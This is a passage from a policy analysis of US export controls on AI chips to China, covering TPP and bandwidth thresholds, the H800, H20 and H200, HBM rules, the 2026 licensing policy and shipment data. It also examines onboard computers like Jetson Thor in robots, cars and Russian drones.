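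A month before DeepSeek published V3, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that hardware controls were futile. Its main example was Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent had just released with its weights and training code. Tencent said in the accompanying notes that it had used H20s, which were legal to export to China at the time.

The researchers did not train any models themselves. They read Tencent's published code for signs of the hardware:

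- The training script used a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips.
- It used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia has supported only since the generation of the A100.
- It turned on direct transfers between chips in different servers, which Nvidia allows only on data-centre products.

This narrowed the possibilities to the A100, the H100 and their relatives. The code does not show which of these chips Tencent used, so the evidence for the H20 is the company's own statement. Gupta and colleagues also found that Tencent had named A100s in the code for an image model, and that a team apparently connected with the company had used eight H100s for a model that generates video games. Tencent may have bought the A100s before the 2022 rule, since many Chinese companies stockpiled them. The H100s are stronger evidence of evasion, but eight chips are only enough for one server.

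This evidence indicates only that Chinese companies had some restricted chips and that at least one company trained a good model on permitted ones, which is a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. Showing that the controls were futile would also require knowing how many chips Tencent used, how long the training took and how the same work would have gone on H100s. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, but its TPP is only 15 per cent of the H100's. If arithmetic speed was the limiting factor, Tencent needed six or seven times as many H20s as H100s for the same work, which is a substantial expense.

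The paper also argues that better software makes old hardware more useful. Developers can train with lower-precision numbers, use mixture-of-experts models and split a model efficiently among many chips. This is a good argument against the idea that a fixed threshold can deny a rival a given capability forever, but a weaker one against the aim of preserving a lead, because American laboratories can use the same methods on faster chips.

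Gupta and colleagues propose a better test, in which the US government would identify the harmful uses it is worried about and then train models for them on restricted hardware to find out what a rival could achieve.

### The case against the number

Defenders of export controls can reply that V3 is weak evidence about controls in general, because the H800 was hardly restricted at all. It was legal to sell to China until the autumn of 2023 and matched the H100's speed at the arithmetic that AI needs. On this view, the case shows that BIS chose a bad threshold. A limit on arithmetic speed alone would have hindered DeepSeek much more. At the same efficiency, the main training run on chips with a TPP just under 4,800 would have taken about six months instead of 54 days, or DeepSeek would have needed about 6,700 chips to finish in the same time. With chips just under 2,400, the run would have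 taken almost a year or required 13,500 chips.

DeepSeek's own account supports this reply. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes the company's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek designed its network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to "policy and regulatory constraints". DeepSeek has a commercial interest in looser controls and may exaggerate their effect, but the unused network capacity is harder to dismiss as exaggeration.

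The reply seems right that the link limit added little to the cost of V3, but it does not prove that a better threshold would have kept DeepSeek from training the model. Six months of training is slow but feasible, and a company with enough money could have bought more chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* goes further and takes V3 as a sign that even the most effective hardware controls could not completely halt progress. V3 is weak evidence for that, since DeepSeek trained it on chips that the original controls had allowed.

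### The October 2023 rewrite

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had recognised the problem more than a year before V3 appeared. When BIS rewrote 3A090 in October 2023, it removed the link limit and added performance density to keep buyers from pooling smaller chips, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. The rule itself is confusing about the link limit, because BIS told a company that had asked how to calculate the link rate that it "retains this parameter", but the new criteria do not contain it.

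Manufacturers could no longer avoid the entry by slowing a chip's links. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quoted an official who called the new rule a "bright line restriction" on chips that exceed either the speed limit or the density limit. The A800 and H800, with TPPs of 4,992 and about 15,800, both came under the new rule. But the chips that Chinese companies had already bought continued to work, and DeepSeek could still train V3 on its H800s in 2024.

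The link limit separated data-centre chips from gaming cards, which have fast arithmetic but little need to exchange data with other cards. BIS lost that advantage when it removed the limit. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has no NVLink, so the original rule did not apply to it. Its 16-bit speed is 330.3 trillion operations per second, from which Gupta and colleagues calculate a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16). That is over 4,800, so the revised rule's exclusion for chips outside data centres does not cover it. Exporters can ship such a card to China after notifying BIS, but Nvidia also made a slower version, the RTX 4090D, which had to be a little over 9 per cent slower than the original to fall below 4,800.

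Whether the rule covers too much here depends on how useful gaming cards are for AI. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies were using them for AI work. Nvidia's driver software blocks direct transfers between these cards, which makes them slower when used in groups. Limits that exist only in software are easier to undo than links missing from the hardware, and in 2024 an American start-up called Tiny Corp published a modified driver that removes the block on the RTX 4090.

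The new thresholds also cover some general-purpose processors (CPUs). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, examined more than 900 products and found 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors that appeared to require notification. Three models of Tachyum's Prodigy processor and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence. Controlling the D1 may not be excessive, because Tesla designed it for training AI. CSET thinks BIS probably did not intend to cover the others. BIS left general-purpose processors out of its list of chip types covered by 3A090, although it named them in a separate, broader entry.

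CPUs have reached the thresholds because manufacturers now add matrix multiplication units so that servers can run AI models without a separate chip. For example, a 64-core processor running at 2.9 billion cycles per second might perform 2,048 8-bit operations per core in each cycle. That is 380 trillion operations per second, or a TPP of about 3,040, which is above the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins for large chips. TPP depends on the clock rate, and CSET notes that BIS has not specified whether CPU exporters should use a processor's normal rate or the faster rate it can reach temporarily.

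Exempting CPUs from export controls could indirectly help China train AI models. According to CSET, companies mainly use CPUs to run finished models, and every model that runs on a CPU could free an AI chip for training. But controlling CPU exports may achieve little. CSET expects American manufacturers to switch off the matrix units in versions made for China, much as Nvidia limited the H800's links, and expects Chinese customers who fear further restrictions to turn to domestic processors.

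## The H20 and H200: a limit on arithmetic speed and the running of models

After BIS dropped the limit on links in October 2023, designers of data-centre chips had to keep down only arithmetic speed and performance density. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the limits on both. The chip has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100, with most of the arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 (148 × 16), just under the practical ceiling of 2,400. Its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 allowed at that speed. The disabled circuits help keep the density down because they still count towards the area.

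Nvidia had no reason to weaken anything else. The H20 keeps the H100's full 900 GB/s of links to other chips, and its memory is larger and faster. The H100 has five working stacks of fast memory, which hold 80 gigabytes and deliver 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s), while the H20 has six, with 96 gigabytes and 4.0 TB/s. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth. This makes it a poor chip for training a large model from scratch, though it can be slightly better than the H100 for running one.

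### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model first processes the prompt, then generates the answer one token at a time. Both phases take about two operations per weight for each token, but they differ in how often the chip has to fetch the weights from memory.

The chip has the whole prompt from the start, so it can fetch the weights of one layer, apply them to every token and go on to the next layer. With a 1,000-token prompt, the chip does 1,000 multiplications with each weight it fetches. The arithmetic units are busy nearly all the time, so their speed determines how long this phase takes.

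In the second phase, each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip must run through the entire model before starting the next. Its internal storage holds only tens of megabytes, far too little for the weights, so it must fetch them all again for every token. Each fetched weight is now used in only one multiplication. The arithmetic units finish almost at once and sit idle until more data arrives, so memory bandwidth determines the speed.

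Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes, which serves one user on one chip. The highest possible writing speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights:

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

For reading, the limit is the chip's 8-bit speed divided by the 140 billion operations that each token needs:

H100: 1,979 trillion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 14,100 tokens per second

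H20: 296 trillion ÷ 140 billion ≈ 2,100 tokens per second

The H100 processes the prompt more than six times as fast as the H20, but this step takes up little of the total time. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the H100 takes 0.7 seconds to process the prompt and 20.9 to generate the answer, a total of 21.6 seconds. The H20 takes 4.7 and 17.5 seconds, a total of 22.2. The H20 finishes first when the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer.

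In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is higher by almost exactly the same proportion, so the claim holds when generating answers for a few users at a time, but not for inference in general.

### Serving many users at once

Companies rarely run a chip for one user at a time. They use batching, in which the chip fetches each weight once and uses it to compute the next token of many users' answers. Fetching the weights takes the same time regardless of the number of users, but the arithmetic grows with each added user and eventually becomes the bottleneck.

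In the example, the H20 reaches that point at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at about 295. The H20 is faster for small batches, but the H100 overtakes it at around 44 users and generates more than six times as many tokens per second with several hundred. On this simple account, a company with many customers would lose as much by using H20s for inference as it would by using them for training.

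This account omits the key-value cache, the intermediate results that the chip keeps in memory for each user's earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Users share the model's weights, but each needs a separate cache. In a typical 70-billion-weight model, the cache takes about 160 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, or 1.6 gigabytes for a text of 10,000 tokens. After storing the weights, an H100 has 10 gigabytes left, enough for six users with texts of that length, and an H20 has 26 gigabytes left, enough for about 16.

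Operators get around this by spreading the model over a server of eight chips. An H100 server has room for about 350 users with texts of that length, and an H20 server for about 425. But each server also has to fetch all of its users' caches for every token, which takes far longer than fetching the weights. At their peak rated speeds, both servers would generate roughly 14,000 tokens per second in total. The H100 therefore has a large advantage when serving many users with short texts, but mostly loses it when the texts are long.

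Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 also suit the H20. With a single user, they need less data fetching and less arithmetic, because the chip uses only the experts selected for the current token. With many users, different tokens go to different experts, so the chip soon has to fetch nearly all the weights but does little arithmetic with each, since each expert serves only a few tokens. V3 selects 8 of 256 experts in a layer for each token, so a batch has to be about 32 times as large as in an ordinary model for the experts' weights to be reused as much. V3's 671 gigabytes of weights also fit in the 768 gigabytes of memory on an eight-chip H20 server, but not in the 640 gigabytes on an eight-chip H100 server.

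An operator with both kinds of chip can use the fast ones to process prompts and the H20s to generate answers. A modest stock of restricted chips then makes a large stock of permitted ones more useful.

### Why running a model now improves it

BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds mainly with training in mind. At the time, a model's ability depended largely on its training compute, and inference was the cost of serving customers. The Institute for Progress argued that this had changed by 2025.

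Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when those chains are longer. More capacity for generating tokens can therefore produce better answers from the same weights. In the single-user example, a chain of 20,000 tokens takes nearly six minutes on the H20 and seven on the H100.

Developers also use inference during training. Reinforcement learning, the method behind most reasoning models, repeats three steps:

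1. The model writes many attempts at each of a set of problems.
2. A program scores them, for instance by checking a final number or running the code.
3. The computers adjust the weights to make the successful attempts more likely.

The first step is ordinary inference. It takes two operations per weight for each token, compared with six for the third step, so it accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic. It takes a larger share of the time because the arithmetic units sit idle for most of the writing phase. In the server example with long texts, the H100s write at about 15 per cent of their peak speed. If they reach 40 per cent while adjusting the weights, writing takes nearly half of the total time. Writing may fall to 5 per cent of peak when most of the chips are waiting for a few very long attempts to finish, and it then takes almost three quarters of the time.

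The H20 is well suited to generating attempts. The chips that do this need updated weights from time to time, but can otherwise work separately from the chips that adjust the weights. A laboratory could use H20s to generate attempts and keep its few fast chips for adjusting the weights.

The limit on arithmetic speed still raises the cost of initial training on large amounts of text, in which the chips process whole documents at once, as they do with prompts. A reasoning model needs that training first, unless its developer starts from published weights.

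### Controls on high-bandwidth memory

BIS does restrict fast memory sold separately. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor and joined to it by thousands of connections. In December 2024, BIS added HBM to 3A090 if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimetre of the stack's area. Each stack in an H20 delivers about 670 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimetres, which is about three times the limit.

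The entry does not cover memory already packaged with a processor, if the package's main function is processing. A Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy the memory stacks separately, but could buy six of them attached to an H20 without one. The H200 is a similar case. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that the chip's newer HBM3e memory is banned for export to China as a separate product.

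The memory control targets Chinese manufacturers, which need HBM for their own AI chips and have little use for a stack that comes attached to an Nvidia processor. The control does seem to hold them back. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (Egan and Sanders, Center for a New American Security, 2026) cites a forecast that Huawei will make only 300,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026 because it cannot get enough HBM. The effect would have come sooner if the plans for the control had not leaked. According to the Institute for Progress, they became known nearly six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM.

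The institute proposed two ways to close the gap for finished chips. BIS could restrict every data-centre chip packaged with HBM that is controlled when exported separately, or add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density. The first option would reuse existing definitions, while the second would be easier to adjust and would also cover a chip that reached a high bandwidth with another kind of memory.

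### The licence demand of April 2025

By early 2025 Chinese companies had about a million H20s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion, by the Institute for Progress's count. In April the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to ship the chips.

BIS imposed the H20 licence requirement without changing 3A090, by using its power to inform a company that particular goods require a licence because of the risk of a forbidden use. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government thus restricted bandwidth through a notice to one company, which used the H20 as the benchmark instead of a published number.

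The Institute for Progress had made the supercomputer argument shortly before. It calculated that a data centre could hold only about 2,700 H20s before it met the legal definition, so the buyers would have had to spread their order of 1.3 million chips over some 500 sites to stay within the law. The calculation depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. At the H20's ordinary 32-bit speed, the limit is about 4,500 chips. The figure of 2,700 fits a speed of 74 trillion operations per second, which the H20 reaches in TF32, a format that takes 32-bit numbers but drops some of their digits before multiplying. Either way, the order would be enough for hundreds of supercomputers.

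*Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposed the restriction, objected that the government was penalising a chip designed to meet the government's own requirements. It also called the H20's specifications comparable to the H100's, which is fair for memory and links but not for arithmetic. The objection about fairness is stronger, because Nvidia had followed the published rule exactly, and a manufacturer that can lose a product it has already made will find it harder to plan around any threshold.

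The government reversed itself within months. In July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) puts H20 sales at about $50 million, out of a total revenue of $57 billion, for the quarter that ended in October 2025.

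### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 the president went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January. It applies to chips that meet both of these conditions:

- a TPP of less than 21,000;
- a total DRAM bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and HBM is one form of it.)

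The limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of chips under the limits.

McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* wrongly describes the conditions as a TPP of less than 21,000 "or" a bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, when the rule requires both. This matters for chips like the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China. Reports gave it half the arithmetic speed of the B300, which would mean a TPP of about 28,000, and a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s. It therefore fails the rule, but would qualify if meeting the bandwidth condition were enough. McGuire also writes that the rule allows chips 13 times as powerful as before. That figure is 21,000 divided by 1,600, the lowest TPP in the 3A090 table. The new limit is only about nine times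 the TPP of the H20, which was legal to sell until April 2025.

A chip that meets both conditions still needs a licence. Meeting them only removes the presumption of denial, and officials may still refuse the application. The bandwidth threshold does not restrict chips like the H20. A chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a bandwidth of 10,000 GB/s would fall outside 3A090 if its density were low enough, and the January rule would then not apply to it.

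BIS's definition of bandwidth covers both HBM and the cheaper memory used on graphics cards. Exporters must count as interconnect bandwidth any connection to memory that they do not count as memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude part of the bandwidth from the total by moving the memory further away.

Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory in its package and its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. None of these is subject to a limit, but they would still help an official judge what a chip is good for, since memory capacity determines how large a model it can hold and how many users it can serve. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm all the figures except power consumption.

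Other conditions restrict quantity and use. The exporter may send China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has sold for use in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its quota would be zero. The applicant must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch. Both provisions discourage the kind of tailoring that produced the H800 and H20. Exports must not delay American orders, and military users must not have access to the chips, even remotely. A buyer that rents out computing power must also promise not to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

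The relaxed policy covers only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. Because Nvidia has the H200 made in Taiwan, the chips must first enter the United States for testing, where the government collects a 25 per cent tariff on them.

### How much the H200 adds

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Writing, one user (tokens/s) | Reading (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
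| H100 | about 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 | 48 | 14,100 |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 | 57 | 2,100 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 69 | 14,100 |

The last two columns use the same 70-billion-weight model as before. The H200 is 20 per cent faster than the H20 at writing for one user and more than six times as fast at reading. A Chinese laboratory that already has H20s would benefit from the H200 mainly in training and in serving large numbers of users.

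Prices show the same pattern. The early 2025 orders averaged about $12,300 per H20. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that favours export controls, estimates in *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* that the tariff could raise at most $6.75 billion on 900,000 chips, which implies a price of $30,000 per H200. At those prices, a dollar spent on H200s buys nearly three times as much arithmetic speed as one spent on H20s, but only half as much memory bandwidth.

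Huawei's 910C is the best Chinese alternative. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives it a TPP of 12,032, about three quarters of the H200's, and a bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, about two thirds of the H200's. The gap is probably wider in practice. The Institute for Progress cites reports that the 910C achieves about 60 per cent of the H100's performance at inference, although the two chips have nearly the same memory bandwidth.

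The size of the quota matters more than the differences between individual chips. Egan and Sanders estimate that Nvidia has sold two million H200s, 85 per cent of them to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips, and AMD's chip brings the total to the equivalent of 890,000 H200s. If the government approved every chip model below the two limits, including the H100, the total would be 2.3 million. They put China's own output for 2026 at the equivalent of 390,000 H200s.

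That last figure is the average of two forecasts, one equivalent by TPP to about 230,000 H200s and the other to about 560,000, so the quota could equal between one and a half and four years of Chinese production. The quota is also uncertain. Egan and Sanders assume that it will hardly grow, because American customers have moved on to newer chips, while IAPS expects it to rise at first by 150,000 chips a quarter.

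IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the full quota would raise China's total processing power in 2026 by more than 250 per cent over what it would otherwise be, and its inference capacity by even more. It also calculates that DeepSeek could serve over 800 million users a month with 100,000 H200s. This figure is theoretical, based on tokens per chip, and depends heavily on how much each user writes and how well the company can fill its batches. The sales could help even a laboratory that can already train a good model, because it may still lack the chips to offer the model to the public or to run the many attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

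IAPS describes the TPP and bandwidth limits as proxies for training capability. Bandwidth is at least as good a proxy for the ability to generate tokens, and the H200 and the MI325X have some of the higher bandwidths of any chips ever sold. The safeguards on use are weaker than those on specifications. BIS can test a chip before export, but as IAPS observes, the H200 cannot be disabled remotely, and a buyer that receives hundreds of thousands of chips at once has little to fear from losing future deliveries.

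ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) argues for selling the H200 to China. It says that China wants its companies to buy domestic chips even when they are worse, so the American ban was giving Beijing what it wanted. It adds that the H200 belongs to a generation Nvidia launched in 2022, and that American companies have since had access to Blackwell, with another generation due in 2026. Egan and Sanders oppose the sales but concede that the American lead will widen despite them if American computing power continues to triple every year and exports to China stay fixed. The chip's age is a weaker argument for allowing sales when the concern is inference rather than training, because inference depends mostly on memory bandwidth, and even the B300's bandwidth, at 8 TB/s, is less than twice the H200's.

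### What reached China

The rule had almost no effect in the first half of 2026. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

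By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited quantities for training, fewer than 200,000 in all, and should favor Chinese processors for inference. This division makes technical sense because Chinese chips are closer to the H200 in small-batch writing speed than the H20, under American export limits, was in arithmetic speed. Inference is also easier to spread over many separate servers than a large training run.

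On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion pays for about 80,000 chips. That is less than a tenth of the quota, and it would add about a fifth to China's own output for the year by Egan and Sanders's estimate. The sales figure is also hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly in Hong Kong, which would be worth about $18 billion. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sales, or the sources may have overstated their number. If the 600,000 chips exist and Beijing lets them in, the effect would be much closer to what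 CNAS and IAPS predicted.

Meanwhile, Chinese demand has returned to chips that need no special permission. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards, a slower product that complies with the export limits, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Most of the cards may not arrive soon. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* cites a report that Nvidia has the supplies to make only a small fraction of them.

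## Robots, cars and drones: the computers carried on board

The H20 and H200 work in racks, with mains power and cooling. A robot, car or drone carries its own computer, and 3A090 rarely covers the chips inside it. Restricting chips built for language models therefore does little to keep a rival from obtaining the onboard computers for autonomous weapons, but it could make the weapons' software harder to build and train.

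### Why a robot does not carry an H100

An H100 in a server draws about 700 watts. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer module for robots that went on sale in 2025, draws between 40 and 130 watts. A full-size humanoid robot has a battery of roughly one kilowatt-hour. An H100 alone would drain it in under an hour and a half, while a Thor at full power would take more than seven hours.

The H100 also needs a separate processor to run the operating system, and strong fans or liquid cooling. A complete server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Jetson Thor combines the AI circuits with a 14-core general-purpose processor and 128 gigabytes of shared memory, and it has inputs for cameras and other sensors.

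Robots compute on board partly because their surroundings would change while they waited for a data centre to process their camera images and send instructions. A car at 108 kilometres per hour travels three metres in a tenth of a second. *VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives two further reasons: wireless connections vary or drop out, and owners may not want camera images to leave the machine. In war, the enemy also jams radio links.

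A remote computer can control a robot if the connection is good. In 2025 Google ran most of its Gemini Robotics model in a data centre and a small part on the robot. The robot responded to camera images after about a quarter of a second, and it moved smoothly because each reply contained a series of movements. A factory could do the same with a server in the next room. Data-centre chips can therefore run some robots, though probably not the kind that worry military planners.

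### What limits an onboard computer

Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, a written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and produces movements. These models are small by the standards of language models. Most of the 18 that Xu and colleagues tested have between half a billion and eight billion weights.

A robot is a single user, so batching does not help, and the time to fetch the weights sets the pace. Take a control model with 3 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 3 gigabytes. Jetson Thor's memory delivers 273 gigabytes per second, so each pass through the model takes at least:

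3 ÷ 273 ≈ 0.011 seconds, or 11 milliseconds

That allows at most about 90 passes per second. When the model plans a sequence of 50 movements, the arithmetic for one pass takes only about 0.6 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed, so halving that speed would hardly affect the rate. An H100 could fetch the same weights in less than a millisecond, so it would run the model much faster on a robot that could carry and power it.

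*End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates the minimum time that one control model would need on Thor and on Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that draws 575 watts. By the paper's figures, Thor is slightly faster at 16-bit arithmetic, but the card's memory is more than six times as fast. The theoretical minimum is 340 milliseconds on Thor and 108 on the card. In tests on the card, the model took 225 milliseconds.

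### Measured control rates

Xu and colleagues timed their 18 models in 19 set-ups. Each set-up had to control a simulated robot arm that carries out 20 movements per second. With standard software, the time per call on Thor ranged from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, and 10 of the 19 set-ups kept up with the arm.

The table also includes results from two other papers. *Accelerating VLA Inference with Perturbation Informed Execution* (2026) reports running times for π0.5, a 2025 model from the American company Physical Intelligence, on Thor and on the older Jetson Orin. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a small model for guiding drones.

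| Model | Module | Milliseconds per call | Calls per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | Thor | 77 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7, standard software | Thor | 119 | 8 |
| GR00T N1.7, optimised | Thor | 46 | 22 |
| π0.5 | Orin | 310 | 3 |
| π0.5 | Thor | 127 | 8 |
| π0.5, optimised | Thor | 44 | 23 |
| LiteVLA-H, one command | Orin | 51 | 20 |
| VLA-0 | Thor | 6,300 | 0.2 |

A slow model can still control a robot if it produces many movements per call. π0.5 usually produces 50, enough for two and a half seconds at 20 movements per second. But the later movements are based on an old picture, which may be acceptable for a robot folding laundry but much less so for a drone flying between trees.

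The number of weights explains little of the variation in speed. VLA-0 has only slightly more weights than GR00T N1.7 but takes 53 times as long, because it writes out its movements as text, one token at a time, and needs 208 tokens per call. For each token, Thor must read all 7.5 gigabytes of weights from memory, which takes 27 milliseconds at its bandwidth, so 208 tokens should take 5.7 seconds, close to the measured 6.3. The faster models either start from a random sequence of movements and refine the whole sequence in a few steps, or produce it all at once.

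Software made a large difference too. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 run 7.2 times as fast on the same module, cutting its time from 318 milliseconds to 44, by compiling the program, merging many small operations into a few large ones and storing the weights in 4 bits. Compiling alone brings the time to about 127 milliseconds, the same as in the other paper. After similar work on GR00T, 39 per cent of the remaining time went to preparing images on the general-purpose processor, whose speed does not depend on the AI circuits that determine the module's TPP.

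Arithmetic speed made little difference when the researchers ran the same tests on an AMD laptop processor. The AMD chip has less than a quarter of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's Thor module but nearly the same memory bandwidth, and 9 of the 19 set-ups kept up with the robot arm, compared with 10 on Thor. Thor's lead grew once the researchers optimised the software, partly because the best tools ran only on Thor.

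*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by calculation. It predicts 19 calls per second on Thor for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and finds that memory limits every part of the model there. On most larger chips, arithmetic limits the parts that process images and language.

### How the rules class Jetson Thor

Nvidia's specifications give Thor 1,035 trillion dense operations per second at 4 bits and 517 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP is therefore:

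1,035 × 4 = 4,140

The 8-bit figure gives almost the same result. Nvidia's advertised figure of 2,070 trillion operations per second includes operations on zeros that the chip skips, so using it would wrongly put Thor well over the limit.

Thor has a TPP of 4,140, below 4,800, and Nvidia sells it for robots, so it qualifies for the exclusion for chips outside data centres. Without the exclusion, a chip with this TPP would need more than 2,580 square millimetres of silicon to stay out of both tiers, over three times the area of an H100. With less than about 700 square millimetres, it would be in 3A090.a, the stricter tier.

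Nvidia (2025) classifies the Drive AGX Thor developer kit, the version for cars, as 4A994.l in its compliance guide. This entry covers computers with a chip that performs at least 8 trillion operations per second, according to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the government's online text of the rules. It is controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, so exporters need a licence under it for only a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea. The entry would fit the Jetson version equally well. A reply on Nvidia's forum, under *Jetson ECCN codes*, puts an older Jetson module in 5A992.c, a class for mass-market products with encryption. These classifications are Nvidia's own judgements, and the company offers no warranty on its *Export Regulations* page that they are right.

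A civilian company in China can thus normally buy Thor without an American licence. The distributor Arrow's *Jetson AGX Thor Developer Kit* page lists a version for several regions, including China. Separate rules require a licence if the exporter knows the buyer is military.

Nvidia's next module may not be excluded. Thor's TPP is nearly four times the roughly 1,100 of the best Jetson Orin, and a module with a TPP 16 per cent higher than Thor's would pass 4,800. Exporters to China would then have to notify BIS before each sale, as they do for fast gaming cards. A module with a lower TPP may still be as good for some tasks, however. Nvidia's cheaper Jetson T4000 has a TPP of 2,400 but the same memory bandwidth as Thor, so it should run the memory-limited part of a control model just as fast.

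A data centre built out of robot modules would be poorly suited to training a large language model, even though four Thors have a little more TPP than one H100. Each module has only about 12.5 GB/s of network capacity, compared with 400 GB/s of chip-to-chip links on the H800, and four modules together have only a third of an H100's memory bandwidth.

### Chinese robots and cars

Chinese manufacturers use both foreign and domestic computers. Unitree, a leading maker of humanoid robots, offers a Jetson Orin in the research version of its G1. Galbot, another robot company, showed a machine with Jetson Thor in Beijing in August 2025. The car makers Xiaomi and Li Auto launched models that year with the automotive version of Thor.

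Others have designed their own chips. NIO and XPeng put theirs into cars in 2025, and each claimed that one of its chips performed as well as several of Nvidia's older Orin chips. Huawei sells its own driving computers. Horizon Robotics supplies many manufacturers, including BYD, and its spin-off, D-Robotics, makes computers for robots.

Horizon rates its top model, the Journey 6P, at 560 trillion operations per second. If that is a dense 8-bit figure, its TPP is 4,480, slightly more than Thor's. The comparison is rough because manufacturers do not always say how they count operations, but it suggests that China lags much less in onboard chips than in data-centre chips. Car chips are easier to design because they need neither stacks of high-bandwidth memory nor fast links to thousands of other chips.

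Manufacturing is the weak point for these products. NIO's chip uses a 5-nanometre process, so it was almost certainly made outside mainland China when the car went on sale. American controls on chip factories and their equipment therefore threaten these products more than 3A090 does.

### Nvidia modules in Russian weapons

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency said it had found a Jetson Orin in a new version of the Shahed attack drone, which Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (Khrystoforov, 2025) reports that the agency had earlier found one in another Russian drone, the V2U, which it described as able to search for and strike targets by itself. *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2026) reports that one was also found in a missile.

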